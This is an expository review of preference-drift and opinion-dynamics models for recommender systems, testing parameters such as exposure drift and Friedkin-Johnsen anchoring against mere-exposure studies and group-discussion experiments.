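### A rough value for γ

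Curmei and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.1$ for their simulations without fitting it to data, but they cite an experiment that gives an idea of its size. In *The mere exposure effect for consumer products*, Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013) invented plausible products, such as a smoke filter, that nobody could have seen before. They varied how often people saw each product and whether the context drew attention to its design. Attractiveness ratings rose linearly with the number of exposures, and more steeply when the context was inconspicuous.

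Curmei and colleagues give the slopes as 0.2 points per exposure on a 7-point scale, and 0.03 points when the exposure was conspicuous. They attribute the result to the paper's first experiment, but the invented products were used in the second experiment, and the first used familiar objects.

To compare these slopes with $\gamma$, suppose that a product starts at 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. The gap to the top is 3 points, so a gain of 0.2 closes about 7% of it and a gain of 0.03 closes 1%. The simulations' 10% is about one and a half times the larger estimate and ten times the smaller one. Closing half the gap takes about 7 showings in the simulations, but would take 10 at the larger estimate and 69 at the smaller one.

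The result depends on the starting point, which the calculation simply assumes.

| Starting rating | Distance to 7 | Share closed by a gain of 0.2 | Share closed by a gain of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 7% | 1% |
| 6 | 1 | 20% | 3% |

It also assumes that a user would rate a perfectly matched item 7. If people would never rate a smoke filter above 5, however often they saw it, the gain of 0.2 closes 20% of the gap instead.

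The linear drift rule also can't reproduce the straight line with any single value of $\gamma$, because its gains shrink along with the gap. Starting from 4, a straight line with a slope of 0.2 reaches 6 after ten exposures and 7 after 15, while a drift rule with the same initial gain reaches only 5.5 and 5.9.

The largest difficulty is applying a laboratory figure to every item in a feed. If each short video shifted a person's tastes by 7%, their earlier tastes would keep only 0.1% of their weight after an evening of 100 videos. Even with a 1% shift per video, they would keep only 37%. People do not replace most of their tastes in one evening, so either the effect per item is far smaller outside the laboratory or much of it wears off. The experiment shows that $\gamma = 0.1$ is not absurd for an unfamiliar product over a few showings, but it does not justify using that value for a simulated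 user who receives thousands of recommendations.

### Items people dislike at first

Under the linear rule, showing a user an item of length 1 once raises its value to them from $v$ by $\gamma(1 - v)$, so the items the user likes least gain the most. Curmei and colleagues give the example of Alice, who does not care for sports but comes to appreciate them after seeing enough sports content.

Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, tested how people reacted to repeatedly smelling odors that ranged from unpleasant to very pleasant. Over several spaced sessions, participants became more familiar with all of them. The table compares the results with the rule's predictions for $\gamma = 0.1$, using invented values to represent the four kinds of smell.

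| Kind of smell | Assumed initial value | Gain from one exposure under the rule | Change in pleasantness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | −0.8 | 0.18 | None |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.10 | Increase |
| Mildly pleasant | 0.3 | 0.07 | Increase |
| Very pleasant | 0.9 | 0.01 | None |

The rule does well except in the top row, where it predicts the biggest change but the experiment showed none. Most experiments on taste fall in the middle rows. In Patricia Pliner's 1982 experiment, people tasted unfamiliar tropical fruit juices up to 20 times and preferred the ones they had tasted most often.

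Pfister and colleagues found a similar limit with politicians' names. In four preregistered online experiments, participants clicked through 40 pages of a fictitious newspaper while tracking share prices. Each page carried a headline that mentioned either Smith or Jones, and one name appeared in at least 95% of the headlines. Participants then voted for one of them in an imaginary election. They preferred the more frequent name when the headlines were neutral or mildly positive, but neither name had a strong advantage when the headlines were clearly negative.

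Pfister and colleagues planned their follow-up experiments using effect sizes that correspond to the frequent name getting about 80% of the votes with neutral-to-positive headlines and 63% with balanced ones. These effects are large for 40 exposures, since earlier work would have predicted a weak effect at that number, but the voters knew nothing else about the candidates. In a field experiment that Pfister and colleagues also describe, people followed a real politician's tweets for a month. They came to feel warmer toward the politician, but the experiment found no effect on how they voted.

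Mrkva and Van Boven offer an explanation for the weak response to disliked items. In their experiments, exposure increased liking and also made evaluations more extreme. Both effects raise the rating of something pleasant. For something unpleasant, the shift toward extremes lowers the rating and can cancel the increase in liking. An update rule that includes only the increase in liking would overstate how easily a recommender can win people over to content they dislike. These results do not show people turning against such content either, since ratings of the unpleasant smells did not change.

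### One song or the whole genre

Preference vectors also build in the assumption that exposure to one item changes a user's taste for similar items. When a user watches a cooking lesson and their vector moves toward it, every other cooking video becomes more attractive too. Most exposure experiments cannot test this, because participants rate the same items they were shown.

In a 1937 study that Zajonc describes, Abraham Maslow showed people 15 paintings by great masters on four successive days. Six days later he mixed them with 15 new paintings by the same artists, and people preferred the ones they had seen. The preference must therefore have been at least partly for the individual pictures. A model whose vectors represented only the artist could not reproduce it, because the familiar and new paintings would gain equally. Later work on art generally gives weaker results. *The Influence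 of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* cites a meta-analysis in which the exposure effect was smaller for paintings and line drawings than for other stimuli, and *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found no effect for painted portraits among 24 participants.

Music is closer to what recommenders serve, and researchers have studied it for longer. In a 1924 experiment by Moore and Gilliland, also in Zajonc's review, people heard classical and jazz records once a week for 25 weeks. They came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz did not change. Zajonc warns that many of these early studies took place in classrooms, where experimenters often revealed their own preferences and students could hear each other's answers.

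The modern results also suggest that repeated exposure has a real but slow effect on liking for individual pieces. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, 21 people heard melodies 0, 2, 8 or 32 times, and the only clear difference in liking was between 32 times and none. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* tested whether people grow to like complex music and tire of simple music, and found that liking rose for both.

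When the test piece is new but similar, the effect can reverse. In *Changing the Tune*, people listened to one, two, four or eight pieces that expressed the same emotion and then rated other music. The more pieces they had heard, the less they liked further music with that emotion. Their liking for music with the contrasting emotion showed no such trend, and after eight pieces they clearly preferred the contrasting music. Under the linear rule, hearing eight sad songs would instead make the next sad song more attractive.

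People also tire of a single item while consuming it. Curmei and colleagues collect several measurements of this on 100-point scales. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. For pictures from an image search, six 10-second viewings reduced enjoyment by between 2 and 8 points, depending on the pictures' sentimental value. The painting's loss of about 4 points per viewing is similar in size to the gain in the invented-products experiment, which was 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 3.3% of the range.

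Curmei and colleagues model this loss as a steady pull toward a fixed baseline, regardless of what the recommender shows. This does not match most of the studies they cite, in which people tired of a particular thing because they were experiencing it. A rule for this kind of boredom would have to lower the value of the item just shown, and probably of similar ones, then let that value recover during a break. A simulation could then include both effects on different timescales, so that users tire of a genre within an evening but still grow fonder of it over months.

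### Changed taste or changed supply

Outside the laboratory, people usually see more of the things they already like, so a correlation between exposure and liking does not show which causes the other. Zajonc compared students' ratings of seven vegetables with the tonnage American farms produced and found a rank correlation of 0.96, but he conceded that farmers might grow more of a vegetable because people like it. A recommender creates the same ambiguity because it chooses what to show each user based on their behaviour. If someone watches more cooking videos this month than last, either their taste or their feed may have changed.

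Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied American households that had moved to a different state. Movers immediately face the new state's shelves, prices and advertising but bring tastes acquired in the old one, so the study could separate the two effects. About 60% of the difference in brand purchases between the two states disappeared right after the move. The rest faded slowly, and half of it remained after more than 20 years.

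The quick part of the adjustment reflects supply, and the slow part is the best evidence here that tastes follow consumption. The slow part is also far slower than the change in any simulation. If a household buys a product ten times a year, halving the gap in 20 years takes 200 purchases, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.35%. This probably understates the effect of each new purchase, because households that still prefer their old brand keep buying it, which maintains the old taste. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the 10% in the simulations unless preferences for videos or songs change much more easily than preferences for groceries, which may well be true.

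In *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) fitted online beer reviews with a model that let each reviewer's level of experience rise over time. Experienced reviewers favoured strong ales more than beginners did, while beginners rated lagers more favourably. Repeated exposure may explain this apparent acquired taste, but there are other possible causes. Reviewers choose their own beers and read each other's opinions, and those still reviewing after several years may have differed from the others at the start. The average can therefore change without any individual changing, as with the niche listeners who left the music platform.

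Even a direct rating can mislead, because a recommender can influence the rating without changing how much the person enjoyed the item. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people a predicted rating for a television show or a joke and then asked for their own. In some conditions, the researchers deliberately set the prediction too high or too low, and people's ratings shifted toward it. The shift grew in proportion to the distortion and depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

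These experiments also weaken the objection that Curmei and colleagues raised to the model by Kalimeris and colleagues, in which the recommender's estimate changes the user directly. When a platform displays its predictions, they can directly affect at least the preferences that users state. The recommender then learns from ratings that its own predictions have shifted, so its predictions can look more accurate than they are even if nobody's taste has changed.

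## Averaging models and the pull of initial opinions

Averaging models come from research on how members of a group influence one another. They usually describe an opinion as a single number, such as 0 for complete opposition to a new tax and 1 for complete support. In this field, $x(t)$ is a user's opinion at round $t$ and $u$ is the position of the content shown, which reverses the letters used above for tastes and items.

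### A group that keeps averaging

In the model Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, usually including their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the nonnegative weight person $i$ gives to person $j$, and each person's weights sum to 1. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, trace this line of work to a 1956 study of social power. They note that the group reaches a consensus under mild conditions on who listens to whom.

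*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) adds a recommender to such a group as an artificial user whose opinion is the position of the item it recommends. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 0.2 and the recommender always shows Anna content at 1. Anna gives a weight of 0.5 to her own opinion, 0.4 to Ben's and 0.1 to the content. Ben never uses the platform and gives equal weight to Anna's opinion and his own. After one round, Anna is at 0.28 and Ben is still at 0.2. After two rounds they are at 0.32 and 0.24, and after 50 they are at 0.95 and 0.94.

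Both opinions keep approaching 1, and the same happens in any group whose members all hear the recommender, either directly or through a chain of other people. This is because each person's new distance from the recommender's position is at most a weighted average of the old distances, and the recommender's own distance is always zero. Anyone who hears the recommender directly therefore ends the round closer to it than the most distant person was at the start. A round later, this is also true of the people who listen to them, and eventually of the whole group. The largest distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every few rounds, so it tends to zero.

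Initial opinions have no effect on where this group ends up, and the weight on the recommender only affects how long it takes to get there. With a single user, the model is the linear drift rule. Only another source that never changes its position can keep the group from converging completely on the recommender's position.

### An opinion that pulls back

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen (1990) in effect gave each person such a source, their own innate opinion:

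$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

$s_i$ is the person's susceptibility. At $s_i = 1$ the person behaves as in DeGroot's model, and at $s_i = 0$ they keep their initial opinion. Many papers instead use stubbornness, $1 - s_i$. The symbol $\lambda$ can mislead, because it means stubbornness in Sprenger's paper and susceptibility in Davidson and Ye's.

For one user and a recommender, the model reduces to

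$$x(t+1) = \alpha\,x(0) + \beta\,x(t) + \gamma\,u, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma = 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the innate opinion, $\beta$ the weight on the current opinion and $\gamma$ the weight on the content. If the content stays constant, the opinion stops moving at the value $x^*$ for which $x^* = \alpha x(0) + \beta x^* + \gamma u$. Since $1-\beta = \alpha+\gamma$, this gives

$$x^* = \frac{\alpha\,x(0) + \gamma\,u}{\alpha+\gamma}, \qquad x^* - x(0) = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}\,\big(u - x(0)\big)$$

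Constant content therefore closes at most a fraction $\gamma/(\alpha+\gamma)$ of the gap between the user and the content, however long it runs.

Suppose a user with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.8$ starts at 0.2 and always sees content at 1. The first update gives $0.02 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.28$, the same as Anna's first step. The next two give 0.344 and 0.395. After ten rounds the user is at 0.557, and the resting point is 0.6, halfway between the innate opinion and the content.

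The distance to the resting point is multiplied by $\beta$ each round. So the ratio of $\gamma$ to $\alpha$ determines where the user ends up, and their sum determines how fast the user gets there.

| Weight on innate opinion, α | Weight on content, γ | Share of the gap closed in the end | Resting point from 0.2 with content at 1 | Rounds to halve the distance to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100% | 1.00 | 7 |
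| 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% | 0.93 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.60 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9% | 0.27 | 6 |

The recommender cannot get past this limit by varying the content. If no item lies beyond $u$, a user whose opinion is below $x^*$ stays below it, because the next opinion is at most $\alpha x(0) + \beta x^* + \gamma u$, which equals $x^*$. Leading the user through intermediate positions helps when only clicked items affect the user's opinion, but not in this model.

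The anchored model also predicts that influence fades. Suppose the recommender stops once the user has reached 0.6, and its weight shifts to the user's current opinion. The user then moves back toward 0.2, halving the remaining distance about every seven rounds. Under the linear drift rule, the user would stay at 0.6.

### Drift with a baseline is the same equation

Curmei and colleagues reach this equation from psychology. Adding their steady pull toward a fixed baseline $b$, which they call hedonic adaptation, to exposure drift gives

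$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \gamma\,\big(u - x(t)\big) + \alpha\,\big(b - x(t)\big) = \alpha\,b + (1-\alpha-\gamma)\,x(t) + \gamma\,u$$

If the baseline is the user's initial taste, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen equation for one user. If preferences are vectors, the equation applies to each entry separately. If the baseline is something else, users drift toward it even without recommendations, and the limit on how far recommendations can steer them is measured from the baseline, not from their initial taste.

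In the simulations that combine the two effects, Curmei and colleagues set drift to 0.1 and adaptation to 0.01. An anchor this weak does not protect users much. If a recommender kept showing one item, the anchor would preserve only $0.01/0.11$, or about 9%, of the gap between the user's initial preferences and that item, so the user would still move 91% of the way to it.

This anchor would also be hard to detect in a short simulation. After ten showings of the same item, drift alone closes 65% of the gap, and drift with the anchor closes 63%. The results separate only in a much longer run, where drift alone closes nearly 100% of the gap and drift with the anchor closes 91%.

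Although the two theories share an equation, evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, students put a sticker on an everyday object, and their happiness with it fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. This is evidence that pleasure fades, but it does not show that people stay attached to their first opinion about, for example, a tax.

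### Individual shifts behind a stable population

If a recommender always showed an anchored user an item exactly at their current opinion, that opinion would never change. The user starts at their innate opinion, so all three terms in the average would be equal. Steering under this model therefore requires something that keeps the content away from the user's opinion, such as the items the recommender happened to try first, a message that many users share, or a catalogue with only a few positions.

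*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) studies the first case. It builds on Rossi, Polderman and Frasca's click model but lets content take any position. Each user reacts more favourably to content closer to their own opinion. The recommender receives only these reactions and keeps showing the item with the best reaction so far. Every $T$ rounds, it shows a random item instead.

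Users move toward whatever the recommender repeats, so the repeated item fits them better over time and a random alternative becomes less likely to beat it. The recommender can therefore keep repeating an arbitrary early recommendation for a long time. In the extreme case, it never explores after the first round, and each user's opinion settles between their innate opinion and the first item they received.

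Lanzetti and colleagues give an example where innate opinions and recommendations have the same bell-shaped distribution. The table shows the results of their formulas for several strengths of the anchor. All distances are in standard deviations of the initial opinions, and the typical shift is the square root of the average squared shift.

| Weight of the innate opinion in the resting point, α/(α+γ) | Final spread of opinions | Typical individual shift | Correlation between initial and final opinions |
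|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the distribution of opinions is exactly the same as before, although each user's final opinion is unrelated to their initial one. With the weak anchor from Curmei's simulations, the spread falls by only 9%, while the typical user moves by 1.29 standard deviations. A survey that samples new people each year could easily miss these changes, but one that follows the same people would detect them immediately.

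The result requires the catalogue to have roughly the same distribution as the users' opinions. In another simulation by Lanzetti and colleagues, innate opinions were spread evenly between 0 and 2 while the recommendations centred on 0, and the whole population visibly moved toward the recommendations.

If the recommender explores by picking a new random item every round, the items a user sees largely average out. With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and the bell-shaped distributions above, the final spread would be 0.53 instead of 0.71, and the typical individual shift would also be 0.53. Exploration therefore changes the population more but individuals less. Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar trade-off across a range of settings when the anchor was weak, and it faded as the anchor got stronger. Their maps scale each kind of change by its own maximum, so they show where each is largest but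 not how the two compare in size.

All users in one of these populations have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and differ only in their innate opinions, which never change. They do not talk to one another.

### One message for a whole network

Friends can either limit a recommender's influence or pass it on. Suppose Anna and Ben each move a weight of 0.1 from their own current opinion to their innate opinion of 0.2. If the recommender still shows Anna content at 1, she settles at 0.50 and Ben at 0.45. If Ben's opinion stayed at 0.2, Anna would settle at 0.33. If Ben saw the same content as Anna and gave it the same weight, both would settle at 0.60. A friend therefore limits the recommender's influence on Anna only to the extent that the friend hears less from the recommender than she does.

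Sprenger and colleagues calculate where each user in a network would settle if the recommender always showed 0 and if it always showed 1. No constant message can take a user outside the range between those two opinions. For the single user with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and an innate opinion of 0.2, the range is 0.1 to 0.6.

In the model of Sprenger and colleagues, the recommender shows everyone the same item, as a television channel does. Its reward falls as the sum of squared distances between users' opinions and the item's position grows. A myopic recommender therefore shows an item at the average opinion. Sprenger and colleagues compare it with a recommender that plans 50 rounds ahead and knows exactly how users influence one another.

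In 1,000 random networks of 20 users, the planner always did slightly better than the myopic recommender. Both changed opinions by similar amounts. In the sparsest networks, the average change compared with having no recommender was 0.5%, but the largest was 92.5% for the planner and 91.6% for the myopic recommender. These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would otherwise have held, so a small change to an opinion near 0 can produce a large percentage.

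The two recommenders differed more in a network with one radical user, who is fixed at 0 and whom nobody else listens to. The other five users start between 0.59 and 0.83 and are only weakly attached to their innate opinions (stubbornness between 0.001 and 0.092). The average of all six initial opinions is 0.585, so even the myopic recommender's first message is below every moderate user's opinion. The moderate users move toward it, which lowers the average further. With no stubbornness, they would eventually follow the recommender to 0.

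The planner shifts opinions further than the myopic recommender because it can gain by making them more alike. The radical will not move, so the planner brings the others closer to the radical to find one message that suits everybody. The planner had a 57% lower long-run cost (the sum of squared distances) than the myopic recommender and shifted opinions by 24.9% more on average. It has this incentive because all users get the same message. If the recommender could show each user a different item, it could match everyone's opinion exactly and earn the highest possible reward without steering anyone.

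Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real platform could achieve the planner's gains, since it would have to know every user's stubbornness and how much each user influences the others. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem with a recommender whose only data are clicks. It uses neural networks to estimate users' opinions and clicking habits from those clicks. It then adds small random changes to its recommendations to learn how the content it shows one user affects the opinions of others.

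This recommender personalises its content and is designed to steer users' opinions toward the centre. Its objective combines clicks with a penalty for opinions far from the centre, and a single parameter sets the balance. In simulations on a Friedkin–Johnsen population, it significantly reduced polarisation while keeping engagement high. The limit on steering still applies, so it cannot move an extreme user much if they are strongly anchored to their initial opinion.

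Chandrasekaran and colleagues give each user separate weights for recommendations and for a constant outside influence. That influence may be the user's initial opinion or something like television or newspapers. The equation is the same for both interpretations, but the implications differ. If the influence is a newspaper, a change in the newspaper's position will change where the user's opinion settles, even if the recommender stays the same.

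### When users decide how much to watch

Davidson and Ye model short-video feeds, in which a user can swipe away at any time. Opinions run from −1 to 1. If a user watches a fraction $w$ of a video with position $c$, the update is

$$x(t+1) = s\,\big[w\,c + (1-w)\,x(t)\big] + (1-s)\,x(0)$$

In the notation above, $\gamma = sw$ and $\alpha = 1-s$. Davidson and Ye set the susceptibility $s$ to 0.9 for all users and repeat the simulations with 0.2. Innate opinions stay fixed, and users influence one another only through the recommender, which promotes videos that others have liked.

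The choice of susceptibility, $s$, strongly affects where an individual user's opinion ends up. Someone who starts at 0.1 and sees only videos at 1 ends up at 0.91 when $s = 0.9$, but at 0.25 when $s = 0.2$. Davidson and Ye report that the lower value makes the recommender's effect much smaller but leaves the overall patterns similar.

Their main simulations had 500 users and ran for 1,000 rounds. When the catalogue contained only the two extreme positions, the population became highly polarized. With three to nine positions, one video often went viral and drew opinions together, especially if the catalogue included a neutral position. With 11 or more positions, most users got content close to their initial opinions, and the distribution of opinions hardly changed. This fits the earlier point that a recommender with a matching item for everyone has little effect on anchored users.

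The benefit of neutral content depends partly on the formula for watch time:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5\,x\,c}}$$

The formula for how much of a video a user watches multiplies the user's opinion by the video's position, so everyone watches half of a neutral video. A user at −1 would watch only 0.7% of a video at 1. When $s = 0.9$, a constant supply of neutral videos would move a user from −1 to −0.18. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that the formula handles neutral content poorly, because even users who agree with it watch only half. But extreme users also watch half, so the formula may overstate how well neutral videos moderate them.

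Because watch time depends on opinion, the content's weight also changes as the user moves. If the recommender kept showing videos at 1 to the user who started at −1, the user would be at −0.81 after 20 rounds and −0.43 after 40. By round 46 the user would be at 0.79, because each small shift makes them watch more, which speeds up the next one. When $s = 0.2$, the same user would stay at almost exactly −1. If attention depends on agreement, the pull of an initial opinion can look strong at first and then fail suddenly, although Davidson and Ye's recommender would be unlikely to keep showing videos that the user hardly watches.

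### Creators who follow their audiences

In the models so far, the available positions do not depend on the users. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026), creators adapt to their audience. Each creator's next position is an average of their current position, their initial position and their current audience's opinions. Users likewise combine their innate and current opinions with their friends' opinions and the content they consume. Each opinion is a vector with one entry per topic.

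A greedy recommender shows users the creators closest to their current opinions. Schüepp and colleagues prove that if users have no friends and creators never change, each user stays with one creator forever and moves closer to that creator's opinion every round. The user's innate opinion still limits how close they get, so they may never fully agree.

Users in this model end up at very different distances from their creator's opinion, because Schüepp and colleagues draw each user's stubbornness at random between 0 and 0.5. For example, suppose users have no friends and divide the rest of their weight between their current opinion (70%) and the content (30%). Those with a stubbornness of 0.5 move 23% of the way from their initial opinion to their creator's, those with 0.1 move 73% of the way, and those with 0 move all the way. A cluster around a creator can therefore contain some people who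 have moved less than a quarter of the way and others who have adopted the creator's view completely.

Schüepp and colleagues propose a recommender that matches content to the average opinion in a user's social neighbourhood instead of the user's own. The neighbourhood includes everyone who can influence the user in at most $d$ steps, so $d = 0$ gives the greedy recommender, which considers only the user's opinion, and $d = 1$ adds the people the user listens to directly. In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, the greedy recommender produced distinct clusters around creators. At $d = 6$ there was less clustering, but the content was much further from users' opinions. At $d = 3$ clustering dropped sharply, while satisfaction, which they define by how close the content is to the user's opinion, remained high.

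Schüepp and colleagues also ran the model on a network of 4,039 Facebook users. The friendships were real, but they assigned the initial opinions themselves, giving similar ones to members of the same community, and placed the creators at random. The test therefore shows how the method behaves on a realistic network, but not whether it would reduce clustering among those people.

Schüepp and colleagues conclude from a theorem that social ties counteract recommendations. In their model, the weights on friends, content and the user's current opinion sum to 1, so giving friends more weight leaves less for the content. But their proof considers only direct effects, and the example of Anna and Ben shows why indirect effects matter. Friends who see the same content and are equally susceptible to it pass its influence on to each other, and they can all end up as far from their innate opinions as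 they would alone. Ties counteract recommendations most when they connect people whom the recommender is pulling in different directions. Averaging over a wide neighbourhood has a similar effect, but it also steers users toward the views of the people around them.

### What if the innate opinion moves?

The studies differ in how they distribute susceptibility, but they all keep the anchor fixed.

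| Study | Susceptibility | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzetti and colleagues | The same for everyone in a population | Initial opinion, fixed |
| Sprenger and colleagues | Differs between users, from none to complete | Initial opinion, fixed |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Separate weights for each user | Initial opinion or outside influence, constant |
| Davidson and Ye | 0.9 for everyone, or 0.2 in the repeat | Initial opinion, fixed |
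| Schüepp and colleagues | Random for each user, with stubbornness between 0 and 0.5 | Initial opinion, fixed for users and creators |

A fixed anchor is plausible over a few weeks, but much less so over years, in which people can come to regard a new opinion as their own. Suppose the anchor $a(t)$ starts at the initial opinion and slowly follows the current one:

$$x(t+1) = \alpha\,a(t) + \beta\,x(t) + \gamma\,u, \qquad a(t+1) = a(t) + \varepsilon\,\big(x(t) - a(t)\big)$$

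For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, both values can stop changing only when $a = x = u$. The limit on steering disappears, and constant content eventually moves the user's opinion all the way to $u$, as in DeGroot's model.

With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the user who starts at 0.2 and sees content at 1 reaches an opinion of 0.62 after 20 rounds, compared with 0.60 for a fixed anchor. The opinion then rises to 0.74 after 100 rounds and 0.96 after 500, whereas with a fixed anchor it would never pass 0.60. A 20-round experiment could hardly distinguish the two models, although they differ in whether a recommender can completely replace a user's opinion.

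## How well averaging models fit measured opinion change

Davidson and Ye cite extensive experiments in support of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) reports that Friedkin and Bullo's *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (2017) claims no other model has had its predictions tested on people in a consistent series of experiments. Proskurnikov and Tempo's *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) makes the narrower claim that experiments have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model for small and medium-sized groups. In the main experiments, three or four people sat around a table and tried to agree, a very different setting from a user reading a feed alone.

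### One hundred chips

Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, asked California undergraduates to divide something up, such as a state budget or the nutrients in the food for a voyage to Hawaii. Each student privately wrote down an answer, discussed the problem with a group for up to 30 minutes, and then privately wrote down a final answer.

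Afterwards, the students each divided 100 imaginary chips among the members of their group, including themselves, to show how much each person had mattered to their final answer. These chips supply all the weights in the model. The share a student keeps is the self-weight $w$, and the model sets that student's susceptibility to $1-w$, so $w$ determines both how much students trust their current opinion and how attached they remain to their first one. The researchers fitted no parameters and calculated where each opinion should settle from the initial answers and the chips.

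| Task | Students | Final answers within the group's initial range | Correlation of predicted and actual final answers | Correlation of predicted and actual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients for a voyage | 80 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Limits on each food group | 80 | 85% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ideal diet within those limits | 80 | 93% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| New posts for three university departments | 118 | 89% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
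| State budget | 118 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The correlations for final answers overstate how well the model fits, because final answers tend to resemble initial ones. In the voyage task, the instructions also confined each nutrient to a narrow band, so even a careless guess would have come close. Predicting the changes in answers is a harder test. The predictions account for 60% to 72% of the variation in those changes, which is impressive for a model with no fitted parameters.

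The column on the initial range allows a test of averaging that doesn't depend on the chips. Whatever the weights, an average of the group's initial answers lies between the lowest and the highest. Between 7% and 15% of students gave a final answer outside that range on at least one quantity, and averaging can't explain those answers. Friedkin and colleagues leave open whether any model could predict them.

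The bigger problem is that the students handed out the chips after they knew how far they had moved. The instructions told them to keep all 100 if the conversation had not influenced them, and none if it had made them abandon their approach. A student who had not moved would report 100, and the model would then "predict" no change. A real forecast would need weights collected before the discussion. Friedkin and colleagues list their reliance on these reports as one of two main limitations, along with not studying groups outside the laboratory.

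### Groups that agree too well

Exact agreement is hard to explain with the anchored model. In that model, anyone who keeps a chip is still influenced by their initial answer, so a group can reach consensus only if everyone who kept a chip started with the agreed answer. Yet 17 of 23 groups reached consensus on the voyage, 28 of 34 on the university posts and 31 of 34 on the budget.

Suppose three people start at 20, 50 and 80, and each keeps 40 chips and gives 30 to each of the others. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts that they will settle at about 37, 50 and 63. DeGroot's model, with the same weights, predicts that all three will end at 50. If they do all end at 50, the actual changes are 30, 0 and −30, while the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted 17, 0 and −17. The correlation between the two sets of changes is 1, although the model got the size of the changes wrong and missed the consensus.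 High correlations are therefore much stronger evidence for averaging in general than for the model's anchor to initial opinions.

A larger experiment shows some sign of the same error. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) studied 30 groups that each discussed 15 issues in sequence. According to *On the Dynamics of Opinions and Influence Systems* (Bullo, 2018), groups of four discussed how confident they would need to be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to choose a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. Each person recorded an opinion before and after the discussion and allocated 100 units of influence, much like the chips.

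Across the 1,800 final opinions, each one-point increase in the predicted opinion was associated with a 0.90-point increase in the final opinion. When the regression also included people's initial opinions, the coefficient on the prediction rose to 1.16 and the coefficient on the initial opinion was −0.28. The second coefficient would be zero if the model had the anchor to initial opinions exactly right, so the negative value suggests that people moved further from their initial opinions than the model predicted.

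The wording of the chips question may be partly responsible. It asked how much each person contributed to the final answer, but the model uses the reply as the weights for a single step and pulls the person back toward the initial answer at every step. For someone who listens to one colleague who never moves, the predicted share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-w+w^2}$$

| Chips kept | Share of the gap closed if the chips describe the final answer | Share closed in the model |
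|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 80 | 20% | 5% |

So a student who honestly reports moving halfway toward a stubborn colleague gets a prediction of only a third.

On problems with a right answer, people who start out wrong seem to drop their view altogether. Friedkin and colleagues also gave 30 groups a small optimisation problem, which 35% of the 104 students initially got wrong. Of those groups, 27 reached consensus, all on the correct solution. Averaging can describe this only if the mistaken students gave their own answer no weight, because a compromise between right and wrong answers would have been wrong.

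Because these experiments compare only initial and settled opinions, they also can't show how much a simulated user should change per video. In the laboratory version of the model, the weight on the current opinion is $w(1-w)$, which never exceeds 0.25, while the simulated user with $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.8. The two could still reach the same settled opinion.

### Susceptibility is not a fixed trait

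Most of the recommender simulations give each user a fixed susceptibility to influence. The 15-issue experiment suggests that people's susceptibility depends partly on how influential they have been. Bullo measures a person's influence on an issue by the share of the group's final opinions that traces back to that person's initial opinion. In a group of four, the average share is 25%.

People who had more influence on earlier issues gave themselves more weight on the next one, and this relationship strengthened over the sequence of issues. Bullo estimates that someone whose average past influence was 10 percentage points higher kept about 5 more of the 100 units of weight for themselves after the first issue, and about 17 more after the fourteenth.

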